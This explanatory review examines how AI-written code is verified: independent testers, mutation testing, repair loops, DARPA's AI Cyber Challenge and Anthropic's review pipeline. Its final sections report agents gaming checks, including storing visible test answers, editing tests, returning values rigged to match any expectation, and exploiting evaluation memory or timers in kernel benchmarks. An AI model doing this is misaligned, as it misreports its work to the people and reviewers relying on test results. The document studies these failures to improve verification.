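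The producer's code passed all visible and hidden tests in all 15 runs, so the study measured missing tests, not misreadings shared by the code and its tests. Its result supports using a fresh context even when the code is right, because tests written only for what the producer had in mind may miss a fault that someone introduces later. Konstantinou's experiment is better evidence about errors already in the code.

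The second hypothesis was that changing the provider would either help or hurt. The same-model verifier did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and worse on none, though GPT-5.5 may simply have been the weaker tester.

Hamdi and colleagues got a more favourable result with models from two providers. In their most reliable set-up, GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it. This pair had an estimated 88.8% chance of succeeding in all of three attempts at a task, compared with 84.7% when the models swapped roles. When each model wrote code alone in a single response, the figures were 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. But the pairs could also run and revise their code, and they used more computation. Without a comparison with a pair of copies of one model, or a single agent with the same resources, we can't tell how much the second provider contributed.

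Separate measurements of coding and test-writing suggest choosing a verifier by how well it writes tests rather than how well it codes. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best coder of 15 models, with 87.1% of its programs correct, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on programs and 82.6% on tests, making it the better tester by this measure. The pairs' own results don't show which model is the better tester, since the pair with Fable as tester submitted 6 wrong programs out of 85 and the other pair 10, a difference small enough to be chance.

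### A faulty test harness

After the runs, Sion and April discovered a defect in their harness, the program that ran the tests. Some tests were functions that needed input values, but the harness called every test without any. These tests therefore failed on every program, including the correct reference version. They made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the study had counted as invalid.

The producer's objections exposed the defect. It received reports of failures from these tests and was allowed to reject any report that contradicted the specification. In one run, it replied that the test functions had been "called without their arguments" and left its code unchanged.

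The defect had not inflated the main result, because the study ignored invalid tests when it counted detected faults. When Sion and April ran the affected tests properly, the verifier still detected 11 faults, while the producer's count fell from one to none. The correction had a much larger effect on false alarms. Tests from the most effective verifier had blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs before the correction, and did so in 8 afterward.

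*VerifierBench* excluded 45 of 267 source tasks because their original checks or answer keys had confirmed defects. In 35 of these tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. A separate verifier therefore needs testing too, including the code that starts the tests and reads their results.

### Writing tests before seeing the code

The most direct remedy is to have the verifier write tests from the specification before it sees the code. Many functions have no written specification, so Zhao and colleagues tried having the model write one by reading the buggy code and describing what the function was meant to do. The code was then removed, and the model wrote tests from the description.

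| What the model saw when it wrote the tests | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for faults first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| Buggy code and a description of its purpose | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, written after looking for faults | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% |
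| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

As in Konstantinou's experiment, extra instructions and text helped little while the model could still see the buggy code. Without the code or a replacement for it, the model had to guess. With the best description, at least one test exposed the bug in roughly twice as many functions, up from an average of 45 to 87 out of 318.

A description written from buggy code can inherit the bug. Two people read all 318 descriptions from each of two models and found that 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 21% of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's preserved the bug. Half of Gemini's bug-preserving descriptions led to at least one test that asserted the buggy behavior, compared with 7% of its other descriptions. A specification written before the code can't inherit the code's bugs, although the model can still misread it.

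The last row of the table complicates the advice, because correct code was the best source. Sion and April found something similar. Their producer's code was correct, and a verifier that saw it alongside the specification caught slightly more faults (93.7%) than one that saw only the specification (90.6%). Seeing the code seems to help when it is correct and hurt when it is wrong, but nobody knows which is the case before the code is verified.

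Sion and April get round this by having the verifier write its first tests from the specification alone. These tests are frozen before the verifier reads the code and adds more. The later tests may copy mistakes in the code, but the earlier ones stay unchanged. Across the five runs on each service, the two sets together caught 220 of 230 planted faults. Of these, 27 were caught only by the first set, 7 only by the second, and 186 by both.

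### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* checks the tests themselves. A tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault in each, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". It then runs the tests on every copy. If every test passes on a copy, either the tests don't check the behaviour that changed or the change didn't affect what the program does. The mutation score is the share of faulty copies that the tests catch.

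The score is more informative than coverage, because a test can run a line of code without checking what it does. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* reports that 41% to 70% of the generated tests passed on both the faulty and the correct program, and so did not detect the fault. Sion and April applied the method directly by showing each verifier up to six faulty copies of the producer's program that the verifier's tests had missed, and letting it write more tests to catch them.

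Tests that score well on automatically generated faults can still miss others. The producer's own tests caught about 95% of the faults generated automatically in the correct services but only 85% of the planted faults, which involved subtler interactions between requirements.

Mutation testing also doesn't check whether the tests expect the right results. Suppose a program contains a bug and its tests expect the buggy result. If one of the planted changes repairs the bug, the tests will fail on that copy, and the tool will record a success. Tests based on a misreading of the specification can therefore get an excellent score. Mutation testing helps find missing tests, but the expected results still have to come from the specification.

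It also takes a lot of computation, since the tests have to run on every copy. The regression-test experiment generated 60,780 copies for 145 changes. Some planted changes also don't affect what the program does, so no test could catch them, and someone may waste time trying. Model-written tests could catch 41% of the copies that the libraries' own tests missed in SciPy and Qiskit, and 72% in pandas. The rest were either harmless or too hard to detect within eight attempts.

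### Reporting failures without sharing the tests

When a verifier finds a fault, it has to give the producer enough information to repair the fault. Sion and April have the verifier return a counterexample, which consists of the input, what the program did and the requirement this violated. The producer never receives the test code, because it could then adjust its program to pass the tests without meeting the requirement. The verifier also does not suggest or write a repair.

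In one run by Hamdi and colleagues, the producer's first program for a stretching material matched a known solution almost exactly. The tester, which could run the program but not read its source, found failures under other loads and on other shapes. After one correction, failures fell from seven to four out of 15 tests. The tester then moved the material's whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved the interior equally, but the result was wrong. The producer traced this to a second error, and its third version passed all 27 tests and the independent evaluation. This tester could suggest causes and corrections, so its role was less strictly separate than the one Sion and April describe.

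Neither experiment shows how much these restrictions help. In the three-service study, the producer's code was correct from the start, so there was nothing to repair. Hamdi and colleagues did not compare their tester with one that shared its test code or repaired the program itself. The case for the restrictions is still reasonable, but it rests on reasoning about what the producer and verifier would do without them. The restrictions are likely to require more rounds of revision, because the producer has less information about each failure. Sion and April allowed three rounds and then reported the requirement as still violated.

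A separate tester can also approve wrong code. All 170 programs from the two coder–tester pairs passed the tester's checks, but 16 failed the independent evaluation. The more reliable pair cost about $66 for 85 attempts, compared with about $39 for Claude Opus 5 working alone with similar tools.

### The cost of false alarms

Independent tests fail more often, sometimes because the tests themselves are wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the descriptions that exposed the most bugs also raised the share of tests that failed on both the buggy and the fixed version, from about 16% to 18%. In the three-service study, at most 2.3% of any verifier's tests had a wrong oracle, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. If each test in a suite of 100 had a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about half of such suites would contain at least one wrong test. Even with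 the corrected harness, the verifier with the 0.7% rate blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

A false alarm takes time to investigate and may lead the producer to break correct code. In the three-service study, the producer received many reports from invalid tests, but every program was still correct at the end. That producer was a strong model with a precise specification and permission to object. A weaker model might have changed its code to satisfy the tests.

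Most of the wrong oracles concerned behaviour that the specification left open. For example, some tests required a service to accept passwords containing characters that it could not encode. Sion and April therefore recommend showing a person which tests the producer disputes and why, instead of letting the tests block the release automatically. In the password example, the person could decide whether users need those characters.

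## What does self-repair achieve with outside feedback?

In *self-repair*, a system changes its own output after a check fails. It works best when the failure report comes from something other than a language model, such as a separate tester, a compiler, a project's existing tests or a crash.

### From a crash to a patch

Suppose a photo program reads an image's width from the start of the file and sets aside memory for rows of that length. A damaged file gives a width of 10 pixels but contains rows of 500, so the program writes past the end of its memory and crashes. A repair loop could then run as follows:

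1. A *fuzzer*, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs, produces the damaged file.
2. A *sanitizer*, a tool that monitors memory use, stops the program at the first illegal write. It reports the line of code and the function calls that led there.
3. The model reads the report and the surrounding code, and writes a patch.
4. A compiler builds the patched program.
5. The system runs the program on the damaged file again to see whether it still crashes.
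6. The system runs the project's existing tests to see whether the patch broke anything that used to work.

If step 4, 5 or 6 fails, the model gets the error message and returns to step 3.

A model that only rereads its code sees the same text as when it made the mistake. The sanitizer's report adds new information, such as an illegal write at line 212 while the program was copying the eleventh pixel. A model could in principle discover this by tracing the program in its reasoning, but that is hard to do reliably in a program with hundreds of thousands of lines. The report also helps the model locate the error, which models often fail to do when they correct themselves unaided. Running the damaged file again then tests whether the patch stopped the crash, without relying on the model's opinion.

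Some feedback is much more informative than other feedback. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes a set of Java repair tasks in which a script tests each patch but gives the model no further guidance about the code. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) contrasts a small test that reports only a 30-second timeout with an end-to-end test, which carries out a user's whole task, such as buying an item. The end-to-end test can report that the "Place order" button stayed disabled because the payment form never loaded, which gives the model somewhere to start.

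None of this helps unless a check fails. The refund agent's own tests all passed, so a repair loop that relied on them would have stopped immediately.

Osmani recommends two other kinds of test that don't need a separate answer for every input. In a *property test*, someone states a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates thousands of inputs to look for an exception. For the shop, the rule could be that if a parcel arrives a day later, the deadline for requesting a refund is also a day later. Code that counts from dispatch breaks this rule on any order. Osmani rightly argues that the generated inputs don't share the bias of the agent that wrote the code. But somebody still has to think of the rule, and an agent that has misread "delivery" is unlikely to write this one.

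A *differential test* runs an old and a new system on the same inputs and flags every difference for investigation. It suits projects that move a program to a new language, because the old program supplies the expected results. But it treats the old program's mistakes as correct unless someone puts them on a list of approved changes.

### Repair or a fresh attempt?

Self-Debug (Xinyun Chen et al., 2023) was an early success. A model ran its program, explained the code to itself and used the results to revise it. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points when tests were available, and by 2 or 3 points on database queries, where the model had no tests. Self-Debug also matched or beat methods that generated more than ten times as many programs.

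Olausson and colleagues tested the efficiency claim more strictly later that year. Once they counted the computation each repair uses, the gains over fresh attempts were often modest and sometimes absent. A failed test gives the model new information, but the model still has to work out the cause, and this seemed to be the main obstacle. When people instead of GPT-4 explained what had gone wrong, the number of successful repairs rose by more than half.

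These experiments used short programs and models that are now very old. Rewriting a 20-line function from scratch takes little compute, but an agent that has spent hours on a large change would waste most of that work if it started over because of one failing test. That favours repair on today's longer tasks, although starting over can still replace a bad design that repair would keep. A system can also do both by running several agents that each repair their own attempt.

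### What the final pass measures

Olausson and colleagues gave the repair loop the same tests they used to judge whether a program was correct. Their results therefore measure how often repair made programs pass those tests, which may differ from how often it made them correct.

Suppose each attempt to fix a bug has a 30% chance of producing a correct patch, a 10% chance of a wrong patch that passes every check, and a 60% chance of a patch that fails a check. A loop that allows five attempts runs out of attempts on about 8% of bugs (0.6⁵).

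| For 100 bugs | Correct patches | Wrong patches that pass | No passing patch | Share of passing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% |
| Up to five attempts | 69 | 23 | 8 | 75% |

The loop more than doubles both the number of correct patches and the number of wrong patches that pass, and a passing patch is no more likely to be correct than before. If each attempt has a chance c of producing a correct patch and a chance w of producing a wrong one that passes, the share of passing patches that are correct is c/(c + w), however many attempts the loop allows.

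Real loops will differ from this calculation in both directions. Good feedback can raise c from one attempt to the next. But easy bugs leave the loop early, so a larger share of later attempts goes to bugs that are harder to fix properly. The model may also learn from the feedback how to pass a particular test without fixing the bug. For example, if the shop's only test is the 5 April request, the agent can pass it by extending the limit from 30 days to 35. Every finished patch has passed the loop's checks, so only a check from outside the loop can show how many are correct.

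### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public trial of automated repair had an outside check. The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, for systems that find and fix security flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study based on the teams' code and the organisers' records, reports that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model use. The scored projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of them planted for the competition. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43.

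All seven systems used a loop much like the one for the photo program. They built each patched program and reran an input that had crashed the original, and six of them also ran the project's tests. Five used only one or some of the known crashing inputs while generating patches, and some of these five systems then tried more inputs before submitting. Two briefly fuzzed the patched program to look for crashes the patch had missed. Three had a language model judge patches, for example on whether they addressed the cause or only hid the symptom.

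The winner, Team Atlanta, combined repair with fresh attempts. It ran eight patching agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed. It scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to other teams' systems breaking down during the final, so the scores are little evidence of how well its repair method worked.

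The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs that any of the seven teams had found, so a patch could fail on an input that its own system had never seen. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on one patching system, reports that the organisers also checked submitted patches by hand after the competition. The paper calls a patch *plausible* if it stops the known crash and passes the project's tests. For the photo program, a patch that rejects every image with a stated width of 10 is plausible if no test uses such an image, but a damaged file with a stated width of 11 would still crash the program.

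Most teams' submitted patches had an accuracy above 75%, but Theori's had 31.7% and Fuzzing Brain's 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures mainly to bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges. The figures don't measure false passes alone, because duplicate patches could also incur penalties, and both teams' systems sometimes patched suspected flaws without an input that triggered them. The scoring rules were fairly lenient, since a team that was right half the time on a challenge lost only 6% of its points there. Even so, the penalty moved Theori from second place to third.

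Google DeepMind's CodeMender, announced in October 2025, uses a similar range of tools, including fuzzers, debuggers and differential tests. It also has a model compare the original code with the patched version to look for unintended changes. DeepMind reported that it had contributed 72 of CodeMender's security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it. This is good evidence that the system can produce useful repairs. To judge the automatic checks, we would also need to know how many patches passed them but failed the researchers' review.

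### When the model has to write its own tests

Many tasks come with no tests and no crash to reproduce. A model can still write several programs and its own tests, then use the results to choose a program. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared this with choosing by tests from outside. It used a compressed version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and scored every chosen program on held-out tests. The model made fresh attempts and did not repair earlier ones, but the experiment shows how much the source of the tests matters.

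| Set of tasks | One attempt | Best of 50, chosen with the model's own tests | Best of 50, chosen with supplied tests | One attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 56.6% |

Self-written tests improved the results on all four sets and brought the small model close to a much larger one. They produced most of the gain that supplied tests did on MBPP+, but only a third of it on BigCodeBench. The BigCodeBench comparison may overstate the benefit of supplied tests, because Galanti and colleagues split each task's existing tests into a visible part and a held-out part, and the two parts may check similar things.

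The method for choosing with self-written tests was CodeT, which dates from 2022. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, use a version that scores each group as

score = (number of tests passed) × √(number of programs in the group)

and picks a program from the group with the highest score. The idea is that correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways and so end up in small groups.

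CodeT goes wrong when the model repeats a mistake. Suppose the model writes ten refund programs, six that wrongly count from dispatch and four that count from arrival. It also writes ten tests. Both groups pass five of the tests, only the dispatch programs pass another three, and only the arrival programs pass the last two. The dispatch group scores 8 × √6, or 19.6, and the arrival group scores 7 × √4, or 14, so CodeT picks a program with the error.

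Individual self-written tests are also often wrong. Taherkhani and colleagues report that only 35% to 51% of one small Google model's tests on BigCodeBench were valid, and 54% to 73% of a Qwen model's tests on another set. Their method raised validity by up to 39%. It has the model question and revise its programs, takes the most common version of each test, and discards tests that fail on the program that the scoring formula picks. In the refund example, this last step would discard the only two tests that could reveal the error.

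Galanti and colleagues separated three reasons why the choice can fail, using up to 500 attempts per task:

- **No correct program.** On LiveCodeBench, the model never solved 57% of the tasks, so better tests could not have helped.
- **Tests that can't tell the programs apart.** If a correct and an incorrect program pass the same tests, no rule based on those tests can choose between them reliably. This cost between 5.4 and 18.6 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks.
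- **A poor choice from informative results.** CodeT lost another 4.3 to 7.7 points by not making the best possible use of the test results.

They suggest that an agent could overcome the second problem by running its programs and using the results to improve its tests. That seems plausible when tests are missing, but not when the tests' expected results are wrong.

### How the Claude Code team reviews code

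Anthropic's Claude Code team combines most of these methods. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and Claude writes about 90% of its code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes the checks on a typical change:

1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
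2. When the author opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add the change to the shared code, automatic checks run on it. A failure blocks the change.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review covers security.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always need a person.
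5. The checks run again on the latest version of the code with the change added.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and other users get it gradually. The team can switch a feature off or undo a change quickly.

Claude also does much of the repair. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command that opens a pull request, reviews it and fixes the findings that Claude judges valid. The command then watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failed checks and reviewers' comments. It won't commit changes to certain files that set rules, including those in the folder where projects usually keep the configuration of their automatic checks. This keeps the checks partly independent of Claude, because Claude can't use the command to loosen them.

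From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang gives no absolute numbers. If the team had merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5%, and merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, reverts would have risen from 50 to 60. The average change would have become more reliable, but users could have encountered slightly more bad changes in total.

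The revert share is still far better evidence than the loop's own verdicts, because it depends on what happened after a change had passed. But it misses faults that nobody has noticed, as well as those a team handles with a new change or by switching off the feature. Recent changes have also had less time to cause problems. The models probably improved over the same months, and Wang reports no comparison group, so the figures can't show how much of the drop came from the review process.

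Osmani reports another gain from Anthropic's internal testing, where Claude's success rate on generating structured files rose by up to 10 percentage points when a separate grader compared its work with a list of criteria. The gains were largest on the hardest problems. The 10-point figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how large the typical gain was.

Feedback from a model reviewer can also keep a loop going without much benefit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Anthropic presented reviewing existing code as a strength when it launched the review tool. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a bug that the tool found in code next to a change, where a human reviewer might not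 have looked. A review cost $15 to $25 on average at launch, so 50 rounds would cost around $1,000. The team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

Repairs made in response to a review can damage correct code. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent wrote a fix, another reviewed it and a weaker one acted on the review. In one case, Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser interpreted colours, and its fix passed all the tests. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but the weaker agent changed more than the review had asked for and broke the fix. Across the experiment, review made no statistically significant difference to the average score. Gentler instructions to the repairing agent reduced the damage. Rerunning the original tests after each repair would also catch some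 of it, since test results don't depend on how persuasive the review was.

### Is Claude reviewing Claude a problem?

In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a developer writing as paddo objects that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. The agents that look for bugs, those that vote on the findings and the security reviewer may therefore share a blind spot. If so, the votes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be, as with Kohli's panel of nine judges.

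The objection applies to the reviews but not to the whole process. Compilers, tests, employees who use the product and users who report faults don't depend on Claude noticing a problem. The programmer Simon Willison reports from a conversation about the product that people still review critical changes, although the team increasingly relies on automated review for its "outer layers". A shared blind spot is therefore most dangerous in a change that the classifier rates as low-risk and that no test covers.

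paddo's evidence comes from a log of reviews between 20 September and 27 October 2026. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, it found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real when it checked the finding, and in 29 it found a serious one. For example, two other models separately found that a program counted a refund twice if the payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

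The log shows that one Claude review left serious bugs in this developer's projects and that a second review by another model was worthwhile. There was no comparison with a second review by Claude, so we can't tell whether the second model's origin made the difference. A fresh Claude review might have found many of the same bugs.

The size of the effect is also uncertain for several reasons. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug were of one large pull request. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. Claude ran at medium effort. It also decided which findings were real, so a shared blind spot could have led it to dismiss a correct finding. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only a sample. paddo acknowledges most of these limits and calls the numbers "a signal,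 not a benchmark".

A smaller coding experiment is better controlled. paddo had models redo past changes to a real project and scored them with the tests from the original fix. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time, so switching models helped where rerunning Claude Opus had not. On another change, however, no model from any company passed.

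Anthropic could test the objection, because its team already turns each past incident into a test case for its reviewer. It could give the same cases to another company's model and count the bugs each one finds. But recent incidents are mostly bugs that Claude's review missed, so a test on those alone would favour the other model. A fair comparison would also need bugs that Claude caught, and changes without bugs, to measure how often each reviewer raises a false alarm.

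## What happens when passing the check is the goal?

A repair loop changes a program until its tests pass, and reinforcement learning can change a model in a similar way when test scores are the reward. In both cases, the tests guide the changes as well as measure the result, so a pass is weaker evidence that the program or model works well. Similarly, a teacher who tests a pupil on 50 words learns very little about the pupil's overall vocabulary if the pupil had the list beforehand.

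*Reward hacking* means passing a check without doing the task the check is meant to verify. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. An agent that extends the refund limit from 30 to 35 days to pass the 5 April test may simply have tried changes until one worked.

### Why so many wrong programs pass

Sion and April point out that far more programs pass the visible tests than meet the specification, because tests cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Suppose the refund code only has to answer yes or no for each of 60 possible numbers of days since delivery. There are 2⁶⁰ possible sets of answers, and one is correct. Ten correct tests settle ten of the answers and leave the other 50 open, so 2⁵⁰ sets of answers pass, about a million billion.

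Nearly all of these are absurd, and nobody trying to implement the rule would write them. So if a programmer has implemented the rule without seeing the tests, ten passes are good evidence that the other 50 answers are right. A loop that runs until the tests pass weakens that evidence, because any wrong program it produces also passes the tests.

### The evaluation gap

The *evaluation gap* is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. Suppose the shop writes 30 tests, picks 10 at random to show the agent and keeps the other 20. The finished program passes all 10 visible tests and 13 of the held-out ones, so the gap is

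100% − 65% = 35 percentage points

The shop split the tests at random, so the two rates would probably have been similar if the agent had never seen any of the tests. A gap this large suggests that the agent fitted its program to the tests it could see.

Sion and April calculate the gap across many programs as the share that pass every visible test minus the share that pass every held-out test. If 19 of 20 programs pass all their visible tests and 12 pass all their held-out tests, the gap is again 35 points. This version is stricter because a program that fails one of 20 held-out tests counts as a complete failure, although its own gap is only 5 points. In either version, poor programs can have a small gap, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

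### How the gap grows with the program

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programs that agents had to build from written specifications. The programs ranged from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test covered one feature, while the held-out tests combined features, as real use would. For a database, separate visible tests checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test could require all three in one query. The specifications called for these combinations, and a reference program for each task passed both sets of tests.

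The agents ran on models including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They scored close to full marks on the visible tests but often much lower on the held-out ones. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

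| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compiler" that stored the visible tests' answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database whose features worked only separately | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The first two rows come from a single run by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex first wrote a real compiler, then a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. The search procedure kept whichever program scored best on the visible tests, so it selected the second, which could not compile anything, and more visible testing would have confirmed that choice.

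Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked alone but failed together, as in the database. Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" too broadly when they apply it to every gap between visible and held-out test scores. Their held-out tests, unlike the shop's 20 tests, were harder than the visible ones, so an honest programmer of limited ability would also show a gap.

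Another of their experiments supports this reading. They added tests of combined features to the visible set to give the agents a reason to make the features work together. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap rose by 25 points, and several others hardly changed. If the agents had lacked only the incentive, the extra tests should have helped on most tasks, so some of the combinations were probably too hard for them.

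The last row shows Claude's C Compiler, whose 186,000 lines Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passes a well-known collection of more than 900 C programs, but its developers never used the SpecBench tests. Nearly all of its gap came from invalid programs, which it often accepted when it should have rejected them. The developers had never tested for this because the collection checks only whether valid programs run correctly. The compiler passed over 97% of the held-out tests that combined features in valid programs.

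### Tests that no honest program can pass

A gap alone doesn't show whether an agent took a shortcut or failed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. If the description asked for a function that recognises prime numbers, for example, an altered test might require it to reject 7. The agents had instructions to follow the description, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Any program that passed had therefore violated the description.

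On tasks drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong, and 54% of the time when the tests required two different results for the same input. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote programs that detected a test, gave a different answer when a request was repeated, or returned a value that counted as equal to whatever the test expected.

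The 54% figure is the clearest evidence of shortcuts because it comes from tests that require two different answers to the same question, which no sensible reading of a task would call for. When a test expects just one wrong result, an agent might reasonably suspect that the test is right and the description is out of date, as happens in ordinary projects, although the instructions told it to report such conflicts.

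Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally took shortcuts more often in ImpossibleBench. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 were exceptions, taking fewer shortcuts than the older Sonnet 3.7. In SpecBench, by contrast, stronger models had smaller gaps. These results are compatible because ability helps an agent both to build a better program, which can close the gap in SpecBench, and to find a workaround, which is the only way to pass in ImpossibleBench. All these models are at least a year old, so the rates may be quite different for the best models of late 2026.

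### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes *kernels*, small programs that carry out single operations, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels. The system then tested many variations and used the fastest correct ones as examples for the next round. On 186 of 250 tasks, its kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. Some were at least 50 times as fast, and Lange and colleagues reported a maximum of 381 times on the project's results page. They also released more than 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

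Outsiders could run the released kernels, and the largest speed-ups did not hold up. In a statement two days later, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana AI thanked readers, including the user main_horse, for testing the kernels. The company said the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes the company's apology and its promise to revise the paper. The company also wrote that it had made the evaluation more robust. Before the announcement, it had thrown out some results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

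*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, the collection of tasks that Sakana AI had used. The evaluation ran a correct reference program immediately before the new kernel, which could then receive the same memory with the right answer still in it. A kernel that did only part of the calculation could therefore pass. *Kevin*'s remedy was to run the new kernel first.

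Sakana AI's check used a separate method, in which a computer ran each kernel and compared the numbers. But it lacked separate control, because the kernels could interfere with the evaluation.

The replacement paper appeared in September 2025. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, report that an updated system's average speed-up on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times once they excluded the flawed tasks. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The new figure fits a forecast by David Ha, the chief executive, who had said after the error came to light that the gains would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"…*

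Lange and colleagues also built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values and measures speed in several ways. The best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on this benchmark when calculating a network's output. Kernels for two of the simpler operations lost some of their advantage on input sizes that the system had not optimised for. Those kernels gave correct results and real speed-ups, but a narrow test would have overstated their usefulness.

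Later systems exploited other loopholes. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model rewarded for speed during training learned to distort the timing, which produced a reported 18-fold speed-up that was "entirely artificial". *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents that hid work from the timer or delayed it until after the measurement. It also describes an isolated evaluation designed to resist such tricks.

Agents can also write good kernels when somebody else runs the contest. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that they won three awards, including a first place, in a contest with 245 submissions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote every line of their kernels.

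Longer optimisation may make the problem worse. The SpecBench team's earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, compared the speed of a kernel on its own with the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks on which only the kernel's own speed improved rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100. Some of these cases may not be reward hacking. If an operation takes 1% of the training time, a real doubling of its speed shortens training by only 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide.

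### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia also built a coding agent that rewrites its own code (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). The agent proposes and makes a change to its tools or working method, then attempts a set of programming tasks. The system archives each version that can still edit code as a possible starting point for further changes. The underlying language model stays the same. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

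At least part of this gain was real. The version developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's share, although the system had never used Polyglot to select that version. The version developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, where it solved 24.5% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the original agent.

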